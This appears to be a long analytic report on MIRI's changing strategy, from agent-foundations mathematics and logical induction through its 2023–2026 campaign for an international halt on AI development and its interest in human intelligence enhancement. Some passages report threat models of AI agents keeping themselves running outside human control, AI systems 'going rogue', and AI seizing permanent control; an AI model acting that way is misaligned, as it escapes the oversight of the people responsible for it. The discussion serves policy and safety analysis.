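These were good reasons to think that MIRI could do mathematics well and interest mathematicians, but they were little evidence about whether the mathematics would make an AI safe. The same is true of the progress that MIRI reported afterwards. MIRI's *2013 in Review* measured output, putting the year's public research on Friendly AI at roughly as much as in all earlier years together. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* expressed more confidence in the same course and cut outreach further.

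Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, explained his reasons more fully in October 2013, when he and Yudkowsky met with three critics: Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, shows that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky backed the same plan for different reasons.

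Yudkowsky thought that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should deal with it. He had little hope that handing a list of safety results to some reckless AI project 30 years later would work, because its builders would have needed to take safety seriously from the start.

Muehlhauser had switched his own preference from strategy research to technical research at the beginning of 2013. He agreed that nobody else was likely to do the technical work, but most of his reasons were different. He expected that trying to design a Friendly AI would teach him things about strategy that he could not learn "from a philosopher's chair", such as how many designs close to a Friendly AI would be worse than an AI that simply killed everyone. He also thought that technical problems would attract more attention from academics and bring in cleverer people, whom he could then get to think about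 strategy.

MIRI could have gained most of those benefits even if its mathematics never aligned an AI, so a failure of the theory would have damaged Yudkowsky's case for the plan much more than Muehlhauser's.

Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also doubted that engineers had to build safety in from the start, because he thought they could add it later with enough safety research. Amodei asked why an AI should be dangerous just because it contained a visual system that had learned from data and that nobody could fully understand. Yudkowsky was mostly happy with such a component, but he objected to letting an opaque process change the AI itself, since one bad change could permanently alter its purpose. Ten thousand successful simulations would not reassure him, because the real world would differ from the simulations.

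The critics had a better sense of where the technology was going. Companies now build their leading AI systems almost entirely from opaque, learned networks, and no leading system follows a design like MIRI's. But these networks choose what the system does as well as supplying vision, and Yudkowsky was much more nervous about opaque processes choosing actions.

### An agent that trusts its successor

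MIRI published its first agenda for agent foundations in 2014. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* credits the agenda to Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. One of the programme's central problems was how an AI could trust a successor that reasons the same way it does.

Suppose an AI acts only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that its action is safe. It designs a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. Before switching the successor on, the AI must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It can't check each action in advance, because the successor is supposed to find actions that the first AI has not thought of. All it knows is that the successor will have a proof from T, so it needs to rely on a general principle:

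If T proves a statement, then the statement is true.

Most people readily accept this principle about their own mathematics, but T cannot prove it about itself. For the false statement 0 = 1, the principle becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". If T could prove this, then since 0 is not 1, it could also prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and therefore that it is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

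Restricting the principle to statements about safety doesn't help. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem implies that T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that T can prove anyway. The first AI would have to prove for itself that each of the successor's actions was safe, which defeats the purpose of having a successor. MIRI named this the Löbian obstacle.

One way around this is to give the successor weaker axioms. Suppose T₁ is a system T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. An AI using T₁ can then trust a successor that uses T₀. If engineers repeat this step up to T₅, an AI using T₅ can build a successor that uses T₄, and so on. After five generations the line reaches T₀ and has to stop. An AI meant to keep improving itself would lose some reasoning power at every step.

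A person would probably settle for being very confident in the successor. The 2012 workshop made some progress toward this with a form of logic that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, went much further and is MIRI's best-known mathematical result.

Standard probability theory doesn't work well for uncertainty about mathematics. It requires anyone who is certain of some axioms to be equally certain of everything that follows from them. Yet a sensible person who knows the definition of pi would give only a 10% chance that some extremely distant digit is a 7.

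Garrabrant's team imagined a market in which every mathematical statement has a share that pays £1 if the statement is true. The reasoner sets the prices, which serve as its probabilities. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A strategy is reasonably fast if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days of trading.

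Suppose the reasoner prices shares in claims that particular digits of pi are 7s at 20p each. A trader who sells these shares pays out £1 about one time in ten, making an average profit of 10p per share. By keeping early bets small enough to limit the possible loss, the trader could keep profiting forever. The reasoner can prevent this only by lowering the price to about 10p, unless the digits have a pattern that can be found quickly.

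The team proved that a computer program can meet this standard, and that a reasoner that meets it learns to trust its own future beliefs. If all the reasoner knows about a statement is that it will later price that statement above 70p, it will price the statement at about 70p or more now. This is a probabilistic analogue of the principle that T could not prove. However, the program is far too slow for practical use, and trusting a successor's beliefs does not settle whether to trust its actions.

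### Why theory had to come first

Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, valued the logical inductor because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, though MIRI did not expect engineers to install one in an AI. He called work of this kind "deconfusion" and gave infinity as an example. At ten, he could not think about infinity without talking nonsense, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. By 20, he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

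Yudkowsky thought that researchers were still deeply confused about ideas such as "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI at a goal. He compared them to people trying to reach the Moon before anyone had invented calculus or Newtonian mechanics. He thought developers could still build general AI without better concepts, just as evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding anything, but that nobody would then know how to aim it.

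Soares also expected the work to be largely serial, since some confusions could not be resolved until others were. Hiring more people does little to speed up such work, so shorter timelines hurt this kind of plan the most.

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, had pointed to this weakness in a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that anyone who tried to make AI friendly without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and would take longer than others to build the first powerful system. Another commenter replied that being first was pointless if the plan might lead to disaster. Both could be right, which would mean that theory was necessary but would come too late.

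### The 2017 push

In 2017 MIRI began a second programme, alongside agent foundations, that involved much more programming. Its most ambitious goal was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. Soares hoped for an equally general method that would produce systems people could understand and direct from the start. His colleagues were also looking for parts of thinking that they could make transparent, and testing alignment problems in software.

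The programme was partly an attempt to address the shortage of time. Agent foundations needed a rare kind of mathematician, but Soares thought excellent engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the new work. MIRI also had more money, and several of its staff were alarmed by how fast machine learning was advancing.

Soares also cited research progress. Fallenstein had begun an earlier version of the work about three years before, and it kept leading to new lines of inquiry. Soares had come across a solution to the original version of MIRI's problem about successors, and he promised a paper that would appear "soon. Or, at least, eventually." The paper was not among the write-ups that MIRI highlighted two years later. He also said that nobody at MIRI working on the new research expected it to die out soon.

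MIRI kept most of its new results private. Its researchers feared that a better understanding of optimisation might help others build powerful AI sooner, and they found they thought more freely when they did not have to worry about publication. Soares also thought half-finished ideas were of little use to outsiders. He accepted that secrecy would make it substantially harder to recruit people, get criticism and raise money.

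### "Largely failed"

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, reported limited progress and a change of course. Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He thought they had been moving too slowly, given when they expected general AI to arrive and how hard they thought alignment would be.

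MIRI's work on agent foundations continued and was not part of the failure. In the same update, MIRI praised new theoretical work by Garrabrant and by Vanessa Kosoy, who was developing a way to reason when none of one's hypotheses is exactly right. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind the 2017 push, and several people stayed on to try to rescue it.

MIRI's leaders said that they also remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and were unlikely to take up a popular one. They therefore abandoned their favourite plan before they had found a replacement. That can be good expected-value reasoning if a search for new plans is more likely to succeed than the old plan, but MIRI published no estimate of either chance. It also did not publish the timeline against which it had judged its work too slow.

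Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Outsiders are much less able to judge, because they have not seen the designs, code or experiments. They cannot tell how much progress was behind the optimism of 2018, whether MIRI stopped too early or too late, or whether another team could succeed by avoiding a particular mistake.

For the same reason, the failure is only weak evidence about how hard alignment is. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that foundations of this kind are possible. A first attempt is certain to fail if they are impossible, but it might also fail 80% of the time if they are possible. Learning of the failure should then raise her probability that they are impossible only from 50% to 56%. To learn more, she would need to know where the attempt went wrong.

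In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee called agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time". The employee also thought that an ambitious research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. This may be a later effort than the one Soares gave up on in 2020, but outsiders can't tell because they have no published results to check.

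### Two years without a favourite

In December 2020, MIRI's leaders were considering whether to host a variety of approaches, commit to something entirely new or carry parts of the 2017 work forward. Over the next two years they adopted none of these as their main strategy. They supported agent foundations and what remained of the 2017 programme on a smaller scale, debated with researchers elsewhere and wrote down their reasons for pessimism. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way to fix it through hard work alone. He published "Death with dignity" in April 2022.

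Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, from June 2022, gives about 40 reasons to expect disaster. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and guessed that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Without it, they would have to get a dangerously powerful system right on the first try, and quickly, because several other groups would be able to build one too within about two years.

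He also considered whether people could simply decide not to build it. He argued that if the most powerful groups all held back, they would only delay the deadline, because weaker groups would catch up as chips and algorithms improved. Removing the deadline would require stopping both hardware and software progress worldwide, which he treated as an extreme condition and did not recommend as a plan.

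A month later, in *On How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*, Soares reviewed about a dozen approaches. He expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its alignment would, so a system might suddenly become far more capable and stop behaving well. He asked how each plan would deal with that.

His comments amount to a ranking, though he gave no scores. He thought best of work that might explain what happens inside a mind, including interpretability, John Wentworth's research on abstraction and some of the theory by Garrabrant and Kosoy, but he did not expect it to be ready in time. He was also open to attempts to raise human intelligence, but had the same doubt about timing. He was much less impressed by plans to train AI to be truthful, to get it to report what it knows or to divide work among many narrow systems, because he thought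 they avoided the central problem.

The ranking depends heavily on Soares's expectation of a sudden jump in ability. Anyone who expects alignment to carry over about as well as ability could reasonably put several of his low-ranked plans near the top. He supported his expectation mainly with arguments and a comparison to human evolution, not with tests of AI systems.

### What the leaders cited when they changed course

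| Change | Main reasons given | What they cited |
|---|---|---|
| 2000: from an open-source AI industry to a private team | Better understanding of seed AI | A result, though only a design on paper |
| 2002 to 2003: theory before code | A mistake in Yudkowsky's reasoning | Neither a result nor a failed project |
| About 2006: community building | Too few suitable researchers and too little money | Neither |
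| 2013: mathematics | MIRI's comparative advantage, other groups' outreach and a productive workshop | A result |
| 2017: engineering-heavy research | Work that more people could speed up, promising ideas and urgency | Results, mostly unpublished |
| 2020: end of the 2017 push as the main focus | Progress too slow for the deadline | A failure |
| 2021 to 2022: no settled favourite | Objections to all the known plans | The earlier failure, and otherwise arguments |

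When MIRI's leaders cited evidence, it was mostly about their own work or what other safety groups were doing. In 2013 they did not cite progress in machine learning as a reason for the new strategy, although neural networks had made a well-known advance in image recognition the year before. By 2018 they cited such progress as a reason to move faster. The record suggests that evidence changed MIRI's plans, but for most of this period that evidence was not about AI systems.

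Some of the strategy changes clearly came from people changing their minds. Yudkowsky helped choose the original plan, later rejected it, and was still a leader when MIRI gave up on the 2017 push. Muehlhauser described his own switch in 2013. The institute also changed directors in 2011 and 2015, so new leadership may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation.

Until the end of 2022, MIRI's leaders had much more hope of a technical solution than of an international agreement to stop.

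## MIRI's turn to halting AI development, 2023 to 2026

In a March 2023 article in TIME magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs. He wanted states to enforce it through an international agreement and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. His *AGI Ruin*, published nine months earlier, had not proposed campaigning for such a ban. By the end of 2023 MIRI had made halting AI development its main aim, and in January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published the reasons.

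### The argument of January 2024

In its strategy update, MIRI put policy first. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of careless or malicious hands. Communications work would support that aim, and research would probably rank below both.

MIRI had become less hopeful about solving alignment in time, though another of its hopes had risen. It thought that the field had made little progress relative to what was needed, and that most researchers were working on side issues or assuming away the central difficulties. This pessimism, which had led MIRI to scale back its own research from late 2020, explains why it was looking for another plan, but not why it chose to pursue a halt in 2023.

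OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 partly explain the timing. They impressed some staff more than expected, and those staff grew more worried that developers could reach artificial general intelligence with few or no further advances in algorithms. MIRI's researchers had already given a median forecast of nine years in that autumn's poll. But if developers mainly need more computing power, governments have something physical to control, since a building full of specialised chips is easier to find than a new algorithm.

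MIRI became more hopeful about politics in 2023. It had tried speaking to the public, and AI risk drew more interest than it would have predicted at the start of the year. Many non-specialists reacted sensibly to Yudkowsky's February interview on the podcast Bankless and to his TIME article, which was the magazine's most-viewed web page for a week. Harlan Stewart, who wrote MIRI's newsletter, said the article also led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, publicly warned about AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In December Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a forum by asking Bourgon and the other guests how likely they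 thought an AI doomsday was.

All this was good evidence that people would listen, but much weaker evidence that governments would stop AI development. Page views include opponents as well as supporters. The three chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that recommends no policy, and their companies went on building more powerful systems. MIRI also recorded its surprise only afterwards. It published no forecast of the public's reaction in January 2023, so outsiders can't check how far the response exceeded its expectations.

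MIRI wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of looked worse. Because this claim is comparative, political failure alone can't refute it. A critic has to show that some other plan has better odds, or that governments were no more open to a halt in 2023 than before. MIRI also saw a reason to campaign even if governments refused at first, because early laws and precedents would be there to build on if a serious but survivable AI disaster later alarmed people.

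### Thiergart's dissent

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, recorded a disagreement in the update's notes. She agreed that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought research was the institute's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to have more staff doing experiments and to work on safety standards, including how regulators could scientifically measure what they were regulating. In her view, government advisers and company decision-makers needed more technical evidence, which philosophical arguments aimed at the public would not provide. She expected more from persuading the companies and building agreement among researchers than from substantial regulation within one to three years.

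MIRI took up part of her advice and soon launched a technical governance team to research how rules for AI could work in practice. Thiergart was one of its first two members. The team's early tasks included finding weaknesses in companies' safety policies and proposing better standards.

Thiergart's three years end in January 2027, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI (the most capable general systems), so her doubts about quick regulation were sound. But MIRI's leaders had also called success very unlikely. They and Thiergart disagreed mainly about which job MIRI should do, and slow legislation supports her position only if the research she wanted would have achieved more.

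### Objections from outside

Some readers doubted that a research institute could make much difference in politics. Others advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, stay close to accepted opinion and save up credibility. In its communications strategy of May 2024, MIRI admitted that it was fairly new to policy and very likely making some mistakes, but it rejected the advice. Many other groups were already building coalitions, and MIRI thought some of their staff privately agreed with it but said something milder in public. It also thought that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that only its full message would move governments to take such drastic measures.

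The point about other groups is persuasive even if bluntness usually works worse than diplomacy, since a movement can use one blunt organisation among many tactful ones. The claim about drastic measures is more doubtful, because governments often reach strict rules through a series of weaker ones. Bluntness did not shut MIRI out of official circles. MIRI reported that Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book polarised journalists but won endorsements from a retired three-star general and several former directors at the National Security Council.

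Another complaint, made by a commenter on the January update, was that MIRI's "giving up" had demoralised motivated young people who might have solved the problem. Another reader, who had also found the news demoralising, replied that people should do what they think will work rather than keep up a plan they have lost faith in so that others will go on trying. That is a good defence of MIRI's honesty, but discouraging researchers still did a lot of harm if MIRI was wrong about alignment research.

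One commenter gave reasons to think alignment might still be solved in time. Perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions, and a field can look stuck until someone finds better concepts. Physicists, for example, spent decades searching for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it. A MIRI employee, replying to a related criticism, was comfortable assuming that nobody would solve alignment in time, but would be much less keen on government intervention without that assumption. For this employee at least, the case for a halt depends more on the difficulty of alignment than on political judgments.

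A critic who had argued with MIRI since 2011 thought it had once been overconfident about solving alignment quickly and was now overconfident about how hard alignment was. If MIRI's message proved wrong, everyone else calling for a pause might lose credibility too. The critic still put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50%, which they considered more than enough to justify a pause. MIRI could therefore ask for much the same policy while claiming less certainty, and would lose less if alignment turned out to be easier than it expects.

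In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's communications strategy, a commenter also criticized Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster. The commenter said he had expected a small group to write a self-improving program and had mocked the neural networks that later succeeded. The first claim fits his plans from 2000. A poor record of predicting what AI would look like is a reason to be less sure of his forecasts of doom, but it is not evidence that the danger is small.

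### What MIRI asks governments to do

MIRI's preferred policy is an immediate halt. Its more modest request is an "off-switch", meaning international controls on AI computing strong enough to stop any dangerous project, along with procedures for using them quickly. A government that thinks it might one day want to stop AI development could support this even if it doesn't believe that superintelligence would kill everyone.

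An off-switch works only if somebody decides to use it in time. In August 2026 the governance team published a framework for predicting which "warning shots" (alarming but survivable incidents) would lead to an effective response. In another recent memo, MIRI warned that AI agents would probably soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control. If so, and if governments wait for an unmistakable emergency, switching off the data centres they know about may no longer be enough.

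The MIRI team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. It favours building an off-switch and then using it for a coordinated halt. The team thought the other three carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In November 2025 the team published a draft agreement that governments might sign, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Members would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

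The ban on research matters because a limit on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve and developers need less computing to match earlier systems. In a December 2025 technical post, MIRI's governance team suggested that the amount needed might be falling by a factor of 60 each year, much faster than many people had thought. Suppose governments set the limit at a thousandth of the computing needed to build a dangerous system. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, the limit keeps that system out of reach for a little over six years. If it falls by a factor of 60, the limit lasts about 20 months. Banning the research would slow this decline, but inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can detect ideas passed between colleagues.

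The team has also studied the problem of cheating. In one project, it looked at capping the speed of the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange a great deal of data, so with a cap in place, inspectors could check that a data centre was running existing AI systems and not training a new one. In another project, the team examined whether cheats could get round an agreement by spreading a training run over many small sites. The team answered the objection that some countries would never join by saying that members could act rather like a defensive military alliance.

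Critics also worry about the effects of enforcement. After a group of public figures signed a statement in October 2025 against building superintelligence for now, the policy writer Dean Ball objected that any concrete version "would not feel nice to sign" and that a global power able to stop superintelligence might itself be terrible, as Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The draft agreement suggests a reply, which is that humanity could probably survive even AI-assisted mass surveillance and police states, but not AI systems able to take control permanently. For people who put the risk of extinction above 90%, as MIRI's research leaders do, that is reason enough to accept the risks of enforcement. Someone who puts it at 5% could reasonably see a lasting mistake in world government as the greater danger.

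In the published version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judged that the proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at the time, but that further advances in AI could weaken it. They also wrote that the political will for it did not yet exist.

MIRI's communications team has been trying to create that will. The team began 2024 with two people, according to MIRI's review of that year, and had about seven by the end of 2025. Its largest project was the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. They may have been polite, and MIRI wrote that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action.

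MIRI has since broadened its methods. In June 2026 it announced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI hoped that readers who don't usually think about extinction would come to trust the service's writers on that subject too. Its goal was still a global halt, and in an article for The Hill, a Washington newspaper, it also urged the US government to organise one.

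### Whether a halt was nearer by late 2026

American opinion had moved a long way towards caution. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC reported that 64% of US adults held that view and only 8% thought development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. After the November midterms, a headline in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* said the results had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. None of this measures support for a halt, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want only better testing.

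Politicians changed their positions faster than the polls might suggest. At a forum he hosted in April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat". Five months later he called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. His legislation would also direct the federal government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) described bills with the same aim in the US and the UK. The US ban's most visible backers were progressives (Wu, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026), but some Republicans were also paying attention. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) set out his forecasts for a subcommittee chaired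 by the Republican Josh Hawley.

Companies also began to slow down a little. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed training its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the delay was at least six weeks and was due to a higher standard for security and alignment, not an incident.

| Measure | What it would stop | Where | Status in early December 2026 |
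|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and some AI research, until superintelligence can be built safely | Member countries, with pressure on others | A research proposal |
| Bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced AI development until federal safeguards exist | United States, with a duty to seek a worldwide ban | Not law |
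| Three main bills on frontier AI | Models that the government finds dangerous | United States | Not law |
| Anthropic's delay | Initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks | One company | Under way |

The three frontier bills would do part of what MIRI means by an off-switch. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the news site Transformer reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They would not bind other countries, and a regulator that reviews one model at a time might never stop the whole field. MIRI warned in 2024 that the usual political process would weaken strong laws into ineffective compromises. It has still welcomed partial measures, and its governance team called an earlier bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal "an exciting step". It is still unclear whether such laws lead towards a halt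 or reduce the demand for one.

Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence. It shows that a leading company will make some sacrifice for safety without waiting for its rivals. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate, from the AI Futures Project's model, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei also rejects MIRI's aim, calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out what he wants from lawmakers, including risk assessments, outside evaluators working inside the companies and a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. The speed limit is the closest of these to a halt, but the AI race would continue under it.

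Lifland replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international deal was probably necessary. That is close to MIRI's position, but there is little public evidence of progress toward such a deal. In a memo updated in October, MIRI collected statements showing that China has been willing to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017, though admitting foreign inspectors to data centres would be a much larger step.

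A halt was therefore politically closer at the end of 2026 than in 2022, and MIRI's 2023 reading of the public mood looks right. It is less clear that a halt had become more likely to come in time. If a treaty takes three years to negotiate, shortening the median timeline from nine years to two more than halves the chance that the treaty comes first. Anyone whose median fell that far between 2023 and 2026 would have to think governments had become more than twice as likely to agree to a halt for its overall chance to stay the same.

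The same drop in timelines would hurt research that needs 20 years far more, cutting its chance of having that long by a factor of about 200. MIRI's ranking of the two plans therefore still holds for anyone who agrees that alignment needs decades. MIRI may also have kept its preferred plan when forecasts lengthened in late 2025 because a few extra years hardly help a project that Bourgon thought might take generations.

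MIRI's own campaign probably explains only part of the political change. In an autumn 2026 post, MIRI credited the new global conversation about AI to Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation, calls by company heads and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents in which AI systems went rogue. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's resignation post had over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then publicly backed him and put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

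If people are persuaded mainly by events like these, one more interview or article from MIRI may add little. Preparation could still matter a great deal, because alarmed politicians need something specific to adopt. In a small sign of this, the AI Futures Project's response to Amodei listed MIRI's draft agreement as one of two deals the United States could try to negotiate.

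## How making humans smarter became a favoured plan

Yudkowsky and Soares want to use the time gained from a halt to AI development to make humans smarter. Yudkowsky considered such a plan at the start of his career and decided against it.

### Why Yudkowsky put AI first

Yudkowsky (2008) explained that decision in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, for reasons that go back at least to his August 2006 draft. He did not expect any method of producing people beyond the existing human range to arrive in time to matter. Regulators might refuse to approve the experiments, and even geniuses take years to learn their trade.

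He also thought AI would probably come before uploading. A computer that could simulate a whole brain, neuron by neuron, would need far more computing power than the brain has. By the time scientists could scan a brain in that much detail, they would probably also know more than enough about thinking to build an AI from scratch. He compared making an uploaded mind smarter to scaling up a bird to the size of a 747, which would be harder than building the aeroplane.

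Small improvements in intelligence didn't interest him, because anyone who wanted a very clever researcher could already find one. He thought only people smarter than the best existing minds would make alignment easier, but the further a brain moved from its natural design, the greater the risk of madness. A malicious enhanced person might also build a dangerous AI.

His main argument was that if AI turned out to be much harder than enhancement, people who had worked on AI safety in the meantime would have lost little, while if AI turned out to be easier, waiting for enhanced researchers could be fatal. But he said he "may switch jobs" if somebody found a method that was easier and safer than AI, and powerful enough to matter.

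This argument holds only if there is a deadline and ordinary researchers have a fair chance of making AI safe before then. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that halting a technology altogether tended to require a unanimity that was impossible to reach, so he ranked the two plans assuming there would still be a deadline.

### Dai's reply and Muehlhauser's doubts

Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011) ranked them the other way round. Dai, a programmer known for an early design for digital money, thought that people below a certain level of intelligence must have practically no chance of building a safe superintelligence. Humans seemed to him only just intelligent enough to build a dangerous one, and he thought it would be a strange coincidence if a safe one, which has to meet extra requirements, took no more intelligence to build. He suggested using cloning or embryo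 selection to produce many people as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann, with IQs of 180 or more, and trying to delay AI until they grew up.

A commenter objected that if humans could already build dangerous AI, economic and political pressure would make them do it within a few decades, probably before the geniuses were ready. Dai answered that safe AI probably wouldn't be ready by then either. He added that safe AI must be at least as hard to build as unsafe AI, so working on it directly starts at a disadvantage, whereas making humans smarter through biology might be much easier than building either.

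Another commenter doubted that there is such a threshold, because knowledge accumulates. A species barely able to invent windmills might still build a space shuttle, but it would take much longer. If so, a long enough halt to AI development would let people solve alignment without enhancement.

Dai's view already had some support. He mentioned that Justin Shovelain had privately circulated a document arguing for enhancement first, and that most of the two dozen people who saw it agreed or nearly agreed.

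Muehlhauser addressed the question in September 2013 in the series *AI Risk and Opportunity*. He thought that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out how to build a safe AI in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and nobody was racing them. If they failed, he expected the cause to be poor rationality and poor philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either improves much above an IQ of about 140.

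He worried most that enhancement would spread. Once many people had it, economic growth and science, including AI research, would speed up, and he leaned towards thinking that slower-growing worlds had a better chance of making AI safe. He thought only a secret method reserved for safety researchers would clearly help, and that seemed very hard to arrange. He noted that some of his colleagues, including Yudkowsky, disagreed.

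### The change of 2023 and what followed

In a short online statement in 2023, *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands would get*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had stopped believing humanity in its present state would solve alignment, even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He concluded, "You'd need intelligence augmentation first," because he thought neither civilisation at large nor the academic bureaucracy could tell real alignment work from bogus work.

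This is consistent with Muehlhauser's estimate, since someone who expects the work to take a century will agree that 50 years is too short. Both men also blamed bad judgement more than a shortage of cleverness. But if the fault lies in how institutions choose what to fund and believe, making the people inside them cleverer might not fix it, though better institutions might.

The preference is stated more strongly in the notes to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update. Soares and Yudkowsky both held that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability, but should instead pursue enhancement, "e.g., via uploading", and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Others at MIRI had different levels of hope about alignment work, according to the notes.

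Soares also argued that if AI development were halted, regulators would one day have to decide whether it was safe to resume, and they might find that impossible to judge. He thought it was easier to tell whether an enhancement or an upload had worked, and that the risks were far lower.

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, is more cautious. It recommends that humanity invest in several ways forward after a shutdown of AI development, and calls enhancement currently the most promising. Whether it would work "remains very uncertain". Yudkowsky and Soares add that people who dislike the idea can still join them in stopping AI and argue about enhancement later.

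They have also changed the method they emphasise. The 2024 note gave uploading as its example, while the supplement discusses biotechnology. The reading list in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, their appeal to biologists and funders, has headings for genetic engineering and for enhancing adults, but not for uploading.

### Choosing among embryos

Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, each very slightly. Researchers find these variants by comparing the DNA of many people, then add up the estimated effects in one person's genome to get a polygenic score. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (2026) explains that such a score estimates a predisposition; environment also affects intelligence.

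Parents who use IVF can have their embryos tested and the one with the best score implanted. According to *From Genotype to Phenotype* (2021), laboratories test millions of embryos a year, though they first tested for chromosome faults and single-gene diseases.

A standard formula gives the expected gain in IQ points from choosing the best of n embryos:

gain = 15 × i × √(R² / 2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely scores spread. R² is the share of the variation in IQ between people that the genetic score explains. The formula halves it because embryos from the same couple have about half as much genetic variation as the general population. The term i is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws exceeds the mean, on average, which is 1.54 for ten embryos.

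*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) used a polygenic score that explained just over 12% of the differences in IQ. With that score, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gives an expected gain of 15 × 1.54 × √0.06, or about 5.7 IQ points.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score explains 12% | Gain if the score explains 60% |
|---|---|---|
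| 5 | 4.3 points | 9.6 points |
| 10 | 5.7 points | 12.6 points |
| 100 | 9.2 points | 20.6 points |
| 1,000 | 11.9 points | 26.6 points |

Each additional embryo helps less than the one before. Going from ten to a hundred adds only 3.5 points at the lower accuracy, and a couple would be lucky to get ten usable embryos from one round of IVF.

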